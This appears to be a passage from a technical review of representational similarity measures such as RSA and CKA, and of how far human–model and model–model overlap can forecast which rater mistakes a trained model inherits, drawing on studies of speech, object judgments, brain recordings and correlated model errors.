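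Results were more stable with larger sets, as the standard deviation across draws fell from 0.144 with 5 vowels to 0.047 with 12 and 0.023 with 20. Part of that fall is automatic, because any two sets of 20 vowels drawn from the same 28 share at least 12.

A phonetician wouldn't pick vowels at random, so Khaous and Wisniewski also looked separately at sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages. This restriction reduced the variation among five-vowel sets by about a fifth. They also found no convenient summary of what made a set favourable. Four statistics describing how a set covers the range of vowels explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap. They conclude that a study has to list its categories individually.

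The scores also depend on how fine the categories are. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised every score, by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations but only 0.03 for the six strongest. The advantage of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Grouping answers into a few broad kinds could likewise make a poor match between rater and student look closer than it is.

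Phoneticians often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure, but even this routine filter can change a result. In Polish, raising the cut-off from 0 to 100 milliseconds moved the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted they could identify the languages the filter would affect by checking which vowels it removed, but that check had almost no correlation with the actual effect (0.12). The only reliable test was to rerun the comparison with different cut-offs.

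### Choosing items on which raters err

In the earlier example, 125 of the 1,000 comparisons belong to a group that raters usually get wrong. If an analyst treats each comparison as an item and computes the distance between every pair, only 7,750 of the 499,500 distances, or 1.6%, are between two members of the group. A student could therefore arrange that group quite differently from the rater, and the overall score would barely change.

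The item set must therefore contain many examples of the suspected kind. When the suspected kind is padded answers, the set must also vary length and correctness separately, as in the earlier example of four answers. The analyst should use one batch of the rater's judgments to find the error-prone kinds and another to measure overlap, because chance mistakes in a single batch can look like a pattern.

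It is uncertain how far the vowel numbers apply elsewhere. The result about which categories to include comes from one language and concerns items averaged into categories. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that variation between draws would become negligible if every instance were counted separately, and the main part of that prediction held. A study that compares individual answers may therefore be less affected by this problem, though researchers still have to decide which answers to include.

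Another difficulty is that raters usually choose between two answers to the same question, and any reasonable representation places such answers close together. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested whether agreement over a whole item set extends to such close neighbours. Across 16 language models and a broad sample of web text, the average RSA score was about 0.53. It fell to 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20% in at least one model, and to about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%. Some of the drop may occur because distances between neighbours vary less, which leaves less to correlate, although Wu and Khosla construct examples in which the score rises instead.

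Similar items produce low agreement only in some cases. Within groups of sentences that shared a meaning, a task, a context or a set of relations, RSA was between 0.44 and 0.52, about the same as the 0.48 across unrelated sentences. It was lower, at 0.33, only for sentences with the same grammatical form. It is therefore safest to measure agreement on the kind of comparison that raters will make.

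Wu and Khosla also introduce counterfactual RSA, which comes closer to testing for a particular concept. It compares the distances between the original sentences in one model with the distances between original and altered sentences in the other. If the score falls, the agreement depended on the altered property. In their tests, changing the logical scope of a sentence (what a word such as "not" or "every" applies to) reduced agreement more than changing its syntax, its discourse structure or who did what to whom. To test for padding, an experimenter could lengthen some of the answers shown to the student, without adding content, and keep the rater's judgments of the originals. Unlike an ordinary RSA score, a large fall in the counterfactual score would be evidence that the agreement depends on length.

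### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often adjust a model's representation to fit human data before comparing the model with people. This is reasonable, since a model may make all the right distinctions but give them the wrong relative weights. But *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that such flexible fitting can hide real differences between systems, as can averaging scores over many stimuli.

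Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this is. They used a public collection of human odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects, and 20 vision models. For each model, they fitted a matrix W that mixes and reweights the numbers in its representation X. The similarity between images is then

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

and the predicted probability that a person picks image a as the odd one out from a, b and c is

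P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

The more alike b and c are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out. T controls how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan set T so that each model's choices varied as much as people's do. On this task, a person agrees with the majority of other people about 68% of the time.

With W fitted to 4.5 million human choices, several models came close to the best accuracy that human disagreement allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. The experimenters then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices in place of the human ones, and fitted a new W from scratch for each of the 20 models to predict them. Since they knew which model had generated the choices, they could check whether it best predicted choices on new images.

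| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the true model came first (5% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | under 20% |
| About 100,000 | under 50% |
| 4.2 million | under 80% |

The mistakes were systematic. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly ranked as the best match for data that other models had generated. Cutting every representation to 500 dimensions, so that each W had the same number of adjustable values, did not help. Restricting W made the true model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting human choices.

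This is a serious problem for claims that a student organises the world as people do. Real comparisons are harder still, because the human representation is not among the candidates. Predicting inherited mistakes is less clearly affected. Fitting W resembles training on a rater's choices, so if five different students can all reproduce those choices after fitting, all five may be able to learn the rater's errors. In that case, it matters little which of them most resembles a person. The study does rule out using the best fit as evidence of a shared concept. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing items on which the candidate models disagree, which would help to separate the models without collecting millions more judgments.

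### The same score from different networks

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are designed to ignore rotation. Suppose one network has one neuron for threes and another for eights, while a second network spreads both digits across the same two neurons. If a rotation turns one pattern of activity into the other, the distances between images are the same in both networks, so both get the same scores.

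Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately produced such a difference. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with an added objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both kinds recognised about 98.5% of digits. RSA was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. A measure of how the neurons' response profiles were arranged fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks also used more class-specific pathways and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%).

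The difference between neurons may not matter much for inheritance. In the projection theorem, a student that trains only a final weighted sum learns the same errors after any rotation of its representation, because the table K stays the same. The blur result is more worrying, because two students could match a rater equally well on the chosen items and still behave differently on other items, where a developer needs the forecast. However, the gap was only 3.6 percentage points, and Bertram and colleagues themselves regard RSA and CKA as informative about what one can read from a population of neurons.

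### Identical representations, different training

A more basic limit concerns the labels. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved that two tasks can have an RSA score of 1 while training on them changes a network in unrelated ways. The proof uses the output layer, where the change that one example causes depends on two things: the activity a that enters the layer, and the error e, which is the network's predicted probabilities minus the label. For two examples, the corresponding updates g and g′ satisfy

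g · g′ = (a · a′)(e · e′)

Sweeney's measure of update alignment averages the square of this product over examples from the two tasks and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose that one network sorts the same photographs in two ways, as "cat" or "dog" and as "indoors" or "outdoors", and that each task uses only its own two labels. With the four labels in that order, an error on the first task might be (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) and an error on the second (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3). Their product is 0, as it is for every pair of examples, so the update alignment is 0. The network's activity is identical for both tasks, so RSA is 1. When the first task is compared with itself, RSA and update alignment are both 1. No measure that uses only representations, including CKA, can distinguish these two cases.

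The proof matters for predicting inherited mistakes because a supervisor's mistakes enter training through the labels, and so through e. Two raters with the same concepts get the same similarity score with the student, even if one is careful and the other hurries and picks the longer answer, but their labels push the student in different directions. A forecast therefore needs the labels, or other information about how the rater errs, as well as the overlap.

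Sweeney's own measure would need a change to fill that gap. Suppose a student gives both answers a probability of 50%. A label favouring the long answer produces the error (−0.5, 0.5), and one favouring the short answer produces (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of these errors is −0.5, but its square is 0.25, the same as for two identical labels, so the measure would treat a rater who always prefers long answers and one who always prefers short answers as perfectly aligned. Comparing the average updates, which keep their sign, would distinguish the two raters.

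A test on Llama-3.1-8B showed the effect in a real language model. Sweeney kept the questions fixed, each ending in "The answer is", and changed only the words that counted as answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False", so the activity before the answer was identical. Training on one pair helped with the other pairs to very different degrees. A score based on activity alone picked the most helpful pair 20% of the time, which is chance. A score based on errors alone picked it 72% of the time, and the combined measure 67%, though these figures come from only nine runs.

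Comparing representations worked much better when the tasks differed in more ordinary ways. Across 100 kinds of text, choosing by activity alone identified the best of 24 training sources 46% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The combined measure had the same success rate. In small networks, CKA correlated at 0.90 with update alignment over the whole network. Overlap may therefore be a useful guide when the labels follow from what the inputs mean, but it is least reliable when they don't, as when a rater understands an answer but misjudges it.

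### Why the measures may work better than this suggests

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure matters less for hard tasks, because few efficient networks can solve them. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one into the other. Strong alignment means that individual units match, apart from scale. A linear map can mix units freely, so weak alignment would seem to leave a great deal open. Their theorem shows that it sometimes doesn't. If two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the units that the task uses have a real effect on the next layer, then

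share of units that match ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which any such network could solve the task. If a task needs at least 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them match.

The reason is easiest to see with a common type of unit that outputs 0 below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, which leaves a kink in the network's response at the threshold. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so if the two networks are still weakly aligned at the next layer, each kink in one must have a counterpart in the other. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of this result, and show that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the final layer implies alignment at earlier layers.

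This offers an explanation for the digit networks. Recognising digits is easy, so many different internal arrangements work and can get the same score. On a harder task, a high score might justify a stronger conclusion. But the theorem guarantees little when a network has many more units than its task requires, as large language models may well have. The theorem also assumes that the two systems solve the same task. A rater and a model that both judge accuracy well may need many of the same concepts, which gives some reason to expect overlap in what the rater gets right. But a habit of picking long answers isn't part of judging accuracy, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to share it.

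RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance also ranked Khaous and Wisniewski's 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of this agreement came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. Without the controls, the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.91, and in English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes distance was only 0.64.

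In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used 35 vision models to test how well each similarity measure separated families of models with similar design and training. They divided the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores by the typical spread of those scores. RSA reached 3.95, Procrustes distance 3.03 and a linear map 2.02, and values above 2 conventionally count as strong separation. The linear map came last because it can make different representations match, so a high similarity score from it is weaker evidence that two systems are alike beyond containing the same information.

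### Controls for a credible measurement

An overlap score needs a floor. Khaous and Wisniewski express scores as a share of the distance between an untrained network and a perfect match:

(score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

On this scale, the trained speech models' score of 0.90 becomes 80%, and the frequency descriptions' 0.85 becomes 71%. A comparison between raters and a language model should include simple text statistics, such as word count, and a copy of the model with random weights. If word count matches the raters as well as the model does, the model's score is no evidence that it has a richer concept than length.

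It also needs a ceiling, because no model can match a rater more closely than the rater's judgments can be reproduced. The usual way to estimate the ceiling is to split the data in half and compare the halves. For the vowels, agreement between the halves was between 0.97 and 1.00. A mistake that recurs in both halves does not lower the ceiling, which Khaous and Wisniewski treat as a blind spot. This is partly an advantage here, because the forecast is about recurring mistakes, but it also means that a high ceiling is not evidence that the raters are right.

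The analyst should register the items, their grouping, the exclusion rules and the choice of network layer before looking at the student. In the vowel study, reporting each model at its best layer accounted for 46% of the trained models' margin over the frequency descriptions, which have only one layer. Registration also protects against plausible but wrong reasoning. Khaous and Wisniewski recorded ten predictions in advance. The data refuted five outright and confirmed four only in part, and the tenth was never tested.

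Several measures are worth using if they are insensitive to different changes in the representations, as RSA and a linear map are. If both scores are low on items that vary the suspected feature, the student may not represent the distinction at all, although it could still learn to predict the rater in some other way.

Finally, the score has to predict behaviour that the analyst hasn't yet seen. To test this for inherited mistakes, the analyst records which errors the student is expected to pick up, trains one copy on the raters' labels and another on correct ones, and compares the two on new items. The forecast should also be more accurate than one based only on how often the raters make each error and how the student behaves before training, because otherwise measuring the representations hasn't improved it.

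## Comparisons of models with human judgments and brain recordings

Researchers who compare models with people mostly use photographs of objects, single words and short stories, because they have large collections of human judgments and brain recordings for these. This material is very different from the pairs of answers that raters judge, so the results are better evidence about which kinds of concepts people and models share than about any particular rating mistake.

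### Odd-one-out judgments about objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two language models 4.7 million triplets from the odd-one-out collection that Avitan and Golan used. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the photographs, while GPT-3.5 read a name and short description of each object. Both models are now old, but the study is useful because it compares the systems one concept at a time.

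Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions for each system. They gave every object a weight of zero or more on each dimension and adjusted the weights to predict the system's choices as well as possible. Two objects count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. Each object can be described with only a few dimensions, so a person can usually name a dimension, such as "animal-related" or "red", from the objects with the highest weights on it.

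Of these dimensions, 42 of Gemini's and 31 of GPT-3.5's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red and black. The models, but not people, had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock.

These mismatches affect inherited mistakes differently. Suppose raters choosing photographs for a catalogue wrongly favour red objects. A student with no representation of colour can't find a pattern in those choices. But a student with separate dimensions for "livestock" and "wild animals" instead of one for "animals" can add the two together, so it can learn a mistake about animals in general. Matching dimensions one to one would understate this student's ability to learn the mistake, whereas a linear map would detect that ability.

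A dimension may also be missing because of what the experimenters showed the model. GPT-3.5 received no photographs, and Du and colleagues found that describing each picture, not just the type of object, made a language model's choices more like people's. Gemini received the photographs and had some dimensions for shape, but still none for particular colours.

A model's measured similarity to people can also depend on whether the measurement uses its answers or its internal activity. For the open model Qwen2-VL, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, but those computed from its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. That activity came from the part of the model that processes images, so other layers may match human similarities more closely. For Llama 3.1, which read text, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49. *Revealing emergent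 human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that concepts derived from language models could predict people's choices among the photographs, though less accurately than the 67.7% ceiling set by disagreement between people.

A dimension that two systems seem to share can still mean something different in each. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier. They used the network's activity for 24,102 photographs of the same objects to compute its odd-one-out choices on 20 million triplets, then fitted dimensions to those choices. The overall RSA correlation with people was 0.55, while the best-matched single dimensions correlated at up to 0.80.

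One of the closely matched pairs of dimensions concerned animals. Animals scored consistently high on the human dimension, but on the network's dimension some animals scored very low, and cages and mesh scored high. The network's dimensions had seemed to match their labels when examined with standard tools for explaining a network's activity, and only the direct comparison with people revealed the difference. If raters made a mistake about animals, a student with this dimension could learn it, but would also apply it to cages and fail to apply it to some animals. A forecast based on the concept's name would therefore be partly wrong about which items the mistake affects.

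Experts judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, while those of VGG-16 and four other networks were more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. To find what drove individual choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same item for different reasons. Agreement on these triplets is weak evidence that they would agree on others, because the different reasons may lead to different answers there.

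### Ratings of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini on about 4,442 words. People had rated each word on scales such as how exciting it is, how much they experience the thing by smell, and how much they use their torso when dealing with it. For each scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model and a person gave less similar ratings than two people did. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

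| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as excitement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor, such as use of the torso | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

An RSA comparison that combined the scales in each group gave a similar but less clear result. For the OpenAI models, the sensory score was only slightly below the score for scales not tied to the senses, and the motor score was far below it. For the Google models, both scores were far below it. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on the visual scales.

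This seems to suggest that a language model would easily learn raters' mistakes about how exciting a text is, and would struggle with mistakes that come from physical experience. The example prompt in the study, though, asks the model how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could answer well by predicting people, without organising words as they do. The ratings therefore bear at least as much on whether a student can model its raters, like the human simulator in the vault example, as on whether it shares their concepts, and either would help it learn their errors.

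### What a brain score measures

Brain recordings don't depend on how people describe or rate their own concepts. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used fMRI and electrode recordings from people who read or listened to sentences and stories. They looked at the language network, a set of areas in the left hemisphere that respond much more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. They fitted a linear map from each model's activity to the brain signals, then correlated the map's predictions with the recordings for stories or topics left out of the fitting. They divided this correlation by the noise ceiling, here an estimate of how well one person's recordings can be predicted from other people's.

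Suppose other people's brain recordings predict a person's recordings with a correlation of 0.40, and the model's activity predicts them with a correlation of 0.20. The model's score is then 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicts a person's recordings as well as other people's recordings do, not that it captures everything in that person's brain. Anything peculiar to one person counts as noise, so the score can reflect only what people have in common, not one rater's individual habits.

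As with the four answers, a linear map can adjust for differences in emphasis that lower an RSA score. Du and colleagues compared object dimensions from GPT-3.5 and from humans with fMRI recordings. GPT-3.5's dimensions predicted brain activity 90% as well as the human dimensions with a linear map, but only about 60% as well under RSA.

These comparisons, too, need an untrained model as a control. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models with random weights reached about half the score of trained ones, even on topics left out of the fitting. Much of that score came from how these networks combine information from neighbouring words, which requires no knowledge of what the words mean.

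As with concepts, the result depends on which part of the brain is compared, and an average over the whole brain can hide the differences. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, compared 37 models with fMRI recordings of eight people who viewed photographs of scenes. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 regions and applied RSA to each region. Language models, which received captions instead of the pictures, did better than vision models in an area that responds to people and animals, towards the side of the brain. In areas that represent the layout of a scene, the language models scored close to zero or below.

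### Whether similarity rises with capability

Models' similarity to human brain recordings grows early in training and then stops, so developers may not be able to assume that overlap with raters will keep growing as models become more capable. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. Brain scores, which measure this similarity, stayed near those of the untrained models until about 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off. The scores rose along with the models' command of grammar, but the models' knowledge and reasoning continued to improve long after the scores levelled off.

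The choice of brain area may partly explain this plateau. The language network seems to deal mainly with the form of language, so it may contain little that corresponds to what models learn later. A rater who checks whether an answer is correct also relies on other areas, which this comparison leaves out.

Vision research has found a similar levelling off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 models with eight sets of recordings from macaques and people. They fitted the curve

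S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the brain score, X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and the other letters are constants. As X grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches E. Scores levelled off on all eight datasets. More training images helped more than more parameters did, and network designs that differed widely after a little training ended up with similar scores.

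Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that on three benchmarks, the similarity between networks and primates has stopped rising, and in some cases has fallen, as networks reach or exceed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that an image network's training data and objective affected its agreement with human similarity judgments much more than its size and design, which had almost no effect. Networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly, another difference that a global score would hide.

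Some of Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's results look more like convergence. The more alike two people's representations were in a brain region, the more closely vision models matched that region, and a simple curve accounted for 94% of the variation between regions. Both kinds of similarity partly reflect how reliable the recordings are in each region, so the figure overstates how much the models have in common with people. It is also compatible with a plateau, because many models can converge on part of what people share and still fall well short of a full match.

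A plateau would not mean that the risk of inherited mistakes also levels off. In the projection theorem, a student that keeps all its supervisor's distinctions and adds new ones can still express every error in the supervisor's labels. It may look less human under RSA only because the new distinctions account for more of the differences between items.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, examined errors instead of representations. They tested 45 models on 80 object silhouettes and compared their mistakes with those of ten people, using the error consistency measure k, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced. They used the average k between pairs of people as the ceiling. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the ceiling.

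Across the models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so the errors of more accurate models tended to be somewhat more humanlike. The paper's title suggests the opposite. The 30 models that beat people on accuracy but fell short of the ceiling for error consistency reached a median of 78% of it. The four that matched the ceiling were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test used only 80 images.

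Accuracy and the general type of training were still poor guides to a particular model's errors. CLIP and SigLIP both learned by matching pictures with text, but CLIP nearly reached the human ceiling, while SigLIP was more accurate than people and shared little of their pattern of errors.

### From similar representations to shared errors

Forecasting mistakes from representations requires a connection between representations and behaviour, and in language this connection can weaken as a model improves. AlKhamissi and colleagues correlated the reading times of 180 people with how unlikely each word was according to a model. In the first 2 billion or so tokens of training, brain scores and the match with reading times rose together. The relationship between the two then faded, and it became negative late in the training of the larger models. The result shows that a model's behaviour can become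 less human while its representations remain about as brain-like as before, although slow reading isn't itself a mistake.

Human-likeness on one task also only weakly predicts human-likeness on another. Athreya and Malladi used four tasks, including odd-one-out choices about objects and colours. Rank correlations between models' scores on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 was the most human-like image encoder on colour but only average on objects.

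Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, came closer to testing the connection by experiment. Networks and people judged whether two pictures, shown at different times, matched in category, identity or position. Some networks received the pictures through a pretrained image encoder. Others received symbols and numbers for what the object was and its position, size and angle. Bai and colleagues correlated each network's probability of being right with the share of people who were right, across individual trials. Among networks with roughly equal accuracy, the correlation was about 0.20 higher for those that received pictures.

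To find out which part of the network was responsible, the experimenters froze the memory component, which carries information from one picture to the next, after it had trained on one kind of input. They then retrained the layers before and after it on the other kind.

| Input | Memory component | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Trained on symbols | 0.08 |
| Symbols | Trained on pictures | 0.14 |
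| Symbols | Random weights | 0.13 |
| Pictures | Trained on symbols | 0.45 |
| Pictures | Trained on pictures | 0.45 |
| Pictures | Random weights | 0.27 |

When given pictures, a memory component trained on symbols made errors as human-like as those of one trained on pictures. The difference therefore came mainly from how the input represented the objects. The symbols for any two objects are equally far apart, so they don't make a network more likely to confuse objects that look alike to people. An image encoder places similar-looking objects close together, and the network then confuses those objects more often. Making a network err more often did not by itself make its errors more human-like. When the experimenters added noise to the symbols, the correlation with people fell to zero.

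This is fairly good evidence that the arrangement of a representation affects which errors a model shares with people. However, the image encoders had already trained on large collections of pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of using pictures. Bai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between human-like errors and an RSA score, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They computed the RSA score from the networks' answers, not from their internal activity, so both numbers summarise the same behaviour.

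The best model's resemblance to people reached only 64% of the consistency between groups of people. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than people on all three kinds of judgment, but most of the smaller networks trained on pictures for these tasks made errors more like people's.

The small networks learned from correct labels, so any errors they shared with people were not inherited. Raters would struggle to notice such errors because they would tend to make them too. Representational overlap may therefore predict which model errors people will miss better than it predicts which errors people will teach.

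Researchers could use the same tasks to separate the two, since every trial has a definite right answer to compare with people's answers in training. This would probably require many more human answers than Bai and colleagues collected, since they tested people on only 960 trials.

### Similarity and learning from few labels

Overlap might also affect how quickly a student learns from its supervisor, including how quickly it learns mistakes. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analysed this as a problem of communication. A teacher sees a new object and tells the student, one comparison at a time, whether it is closer to one familiar object than to another. The student interprets each answer in its own representation. If the two systems disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries

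C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/C. With 10% disagreement, the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as a student identical to the teacher. With 30%, it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 50% the answers carry no information at all. Beyond that point the number falls again. At 90% disagreement it is back to 1.9, because a student that knows its comparisons are usually reversed can simply reverse them. Learning should therefore be fastest at the two extremes and slowest in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve.

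Sucholutsky and Griffiths used more than 425,000 human similarity judgments to measure how closely 491 image models align with people. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' representations with 1 to 80 labelled examples per category. The most aligned models learned best, and the least aligned generally did better than those in the middle. A similar pattern appeared on photographs chosen because they fool most image classifiers. The five most aligned models got 60% of these right, the five nearest the average got 10%, and the five least aligned got 31%.

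The theory may not explain the U-shape in the data. In the theory, low alignment helps only when a student gets more than half of the comparisons backwards. The experiment ranked models relative to the average, so a model near the bottom could still agree with people on most comparisons. Such models may instead do well because they have good representations of a different kind. The BEiT models, for example, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

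Alignment was also most strongly related to learning on images like those used to measure it. On photographs of everyday objects, it accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits.

The labels in these tests were correct. If the same efficiency applies to wrong labels, a student that organises answers much as its raters do would need fewer examples to learn a mistake that follows from that organisation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths raise the related concern that aligned models may reflect or even amplify social biases in human data, but their experiments don't test this.

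They also point out that human representations may be unhelpful in fields such as protein folding and drug design. In these fields, a student could develop useful distinctions that its raters lack. Low overlap would then be partly a sign of ability, and training on the raters' labels could limit what the student learns.

### Moving a model's representation towards people's

Existing models differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not show whether similarity itself causes any of these effects. Changing one model's representation is a better test. Gokce and colleagues trained image networks alternately to classify pictures and to predict brain responses to them. Brain scores rose in nearly every case and kept rising as the experimenters added recordings, with no clear sign of levelling off. Scores also rose on recordings the networks had not trained on. The plateau from ordinary training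 therefore depends partly on what the network learns to do, and is not a fixed limit on how brain-like a network can be.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method. They fitted a linear transformation of a network's representation to one set of human similarity judgments. The transformed representation agreed substantially better than the original with two other sets of human judgments, so the improvement was not specific to the judgments used for fitting.

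These gains concern brain responses and similarity judgments, not which pictures the networks get wrong. A network could agree better with people about which objects are alike without making more of their mistakes. Testing this would require measuring error consistency before and after the change.

The projection theorem gives a reason to expect some effect on inheritance. A linear transformation can't add information to a representation, but it can make a faint distinction stronger. In the earlier example, with a regularisation constant of 0.01, a pattern of strength 0.0001 kept only 1% of its size. Suppose this pattern triggers the raters' mistake, and the transformation enlarges its direction tenfold because people pay attention to it. Its strength grows a hundredfold, to 0.01, and the student now learns half of the pattern. The same change would help the student learn correct judgments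 that depend on that distinction, so making a model more human could help it learn more of the raters' correct judgments as well as more of their mistakes.

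## Comparisons of models with one another

Measuring the overlap between human raters and a model takes many human judgments, and developers replace their models often. If different models organise inputs in much the same way, an overlap measured on one model may also hold for the next. Similarity between models also matters because developers now often have one model mark another's answers, and a supervisor that shares blind spots with the model it marks will approve the mistakes they cause.

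### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent inputs more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because they thought the networks were approaching a single statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image models.

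Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more similar than they are. The first is width, the number of values in each vector. If two models produced pure noise, with d values for each of n inputs, their CKA score would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 values per input, that is 0.80. The effect is usually smaller in real models, whose activity varies mainly along a limited number of directions, but it grows with width. Neighbour counts largely avoid it. By chance, two models share k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, or about 1% here, however wide they are.

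The second reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores and two 48-layer models give 2,304. With more scores, the highest one tends to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole search over layers, and keep the highest score. After many shuffles, they take the value τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

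max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

An observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result would leave some of the inflation.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and checked how closely each measure followed the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
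|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, even at close range. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The correction itself may partly explain the loss of the global trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the highest score over all layers can penalise larger models, because the chance level of that maximum depends on how many directions a model's activity uses. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). When the comparison used a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the final one, CKA's trend kept its direction after calibration.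 Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

The neighbour result also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so a larger collection makes the test more fine-grained. Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement fell sharply on larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the finer scale, since agreement stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for wider agreement, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbour count.

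Having the same neighbours in two models does not guarantee that a forecast for one will hold for the other. Both models could place every long answer among other long answers, while the first places long and short answers far apart and the second barely separates them. By the projection theorem, the first would learn a rater's preference for length more readily.

### Models that are wrong together

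Goel and colleagues measured convergence in mistakes instead of representations. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

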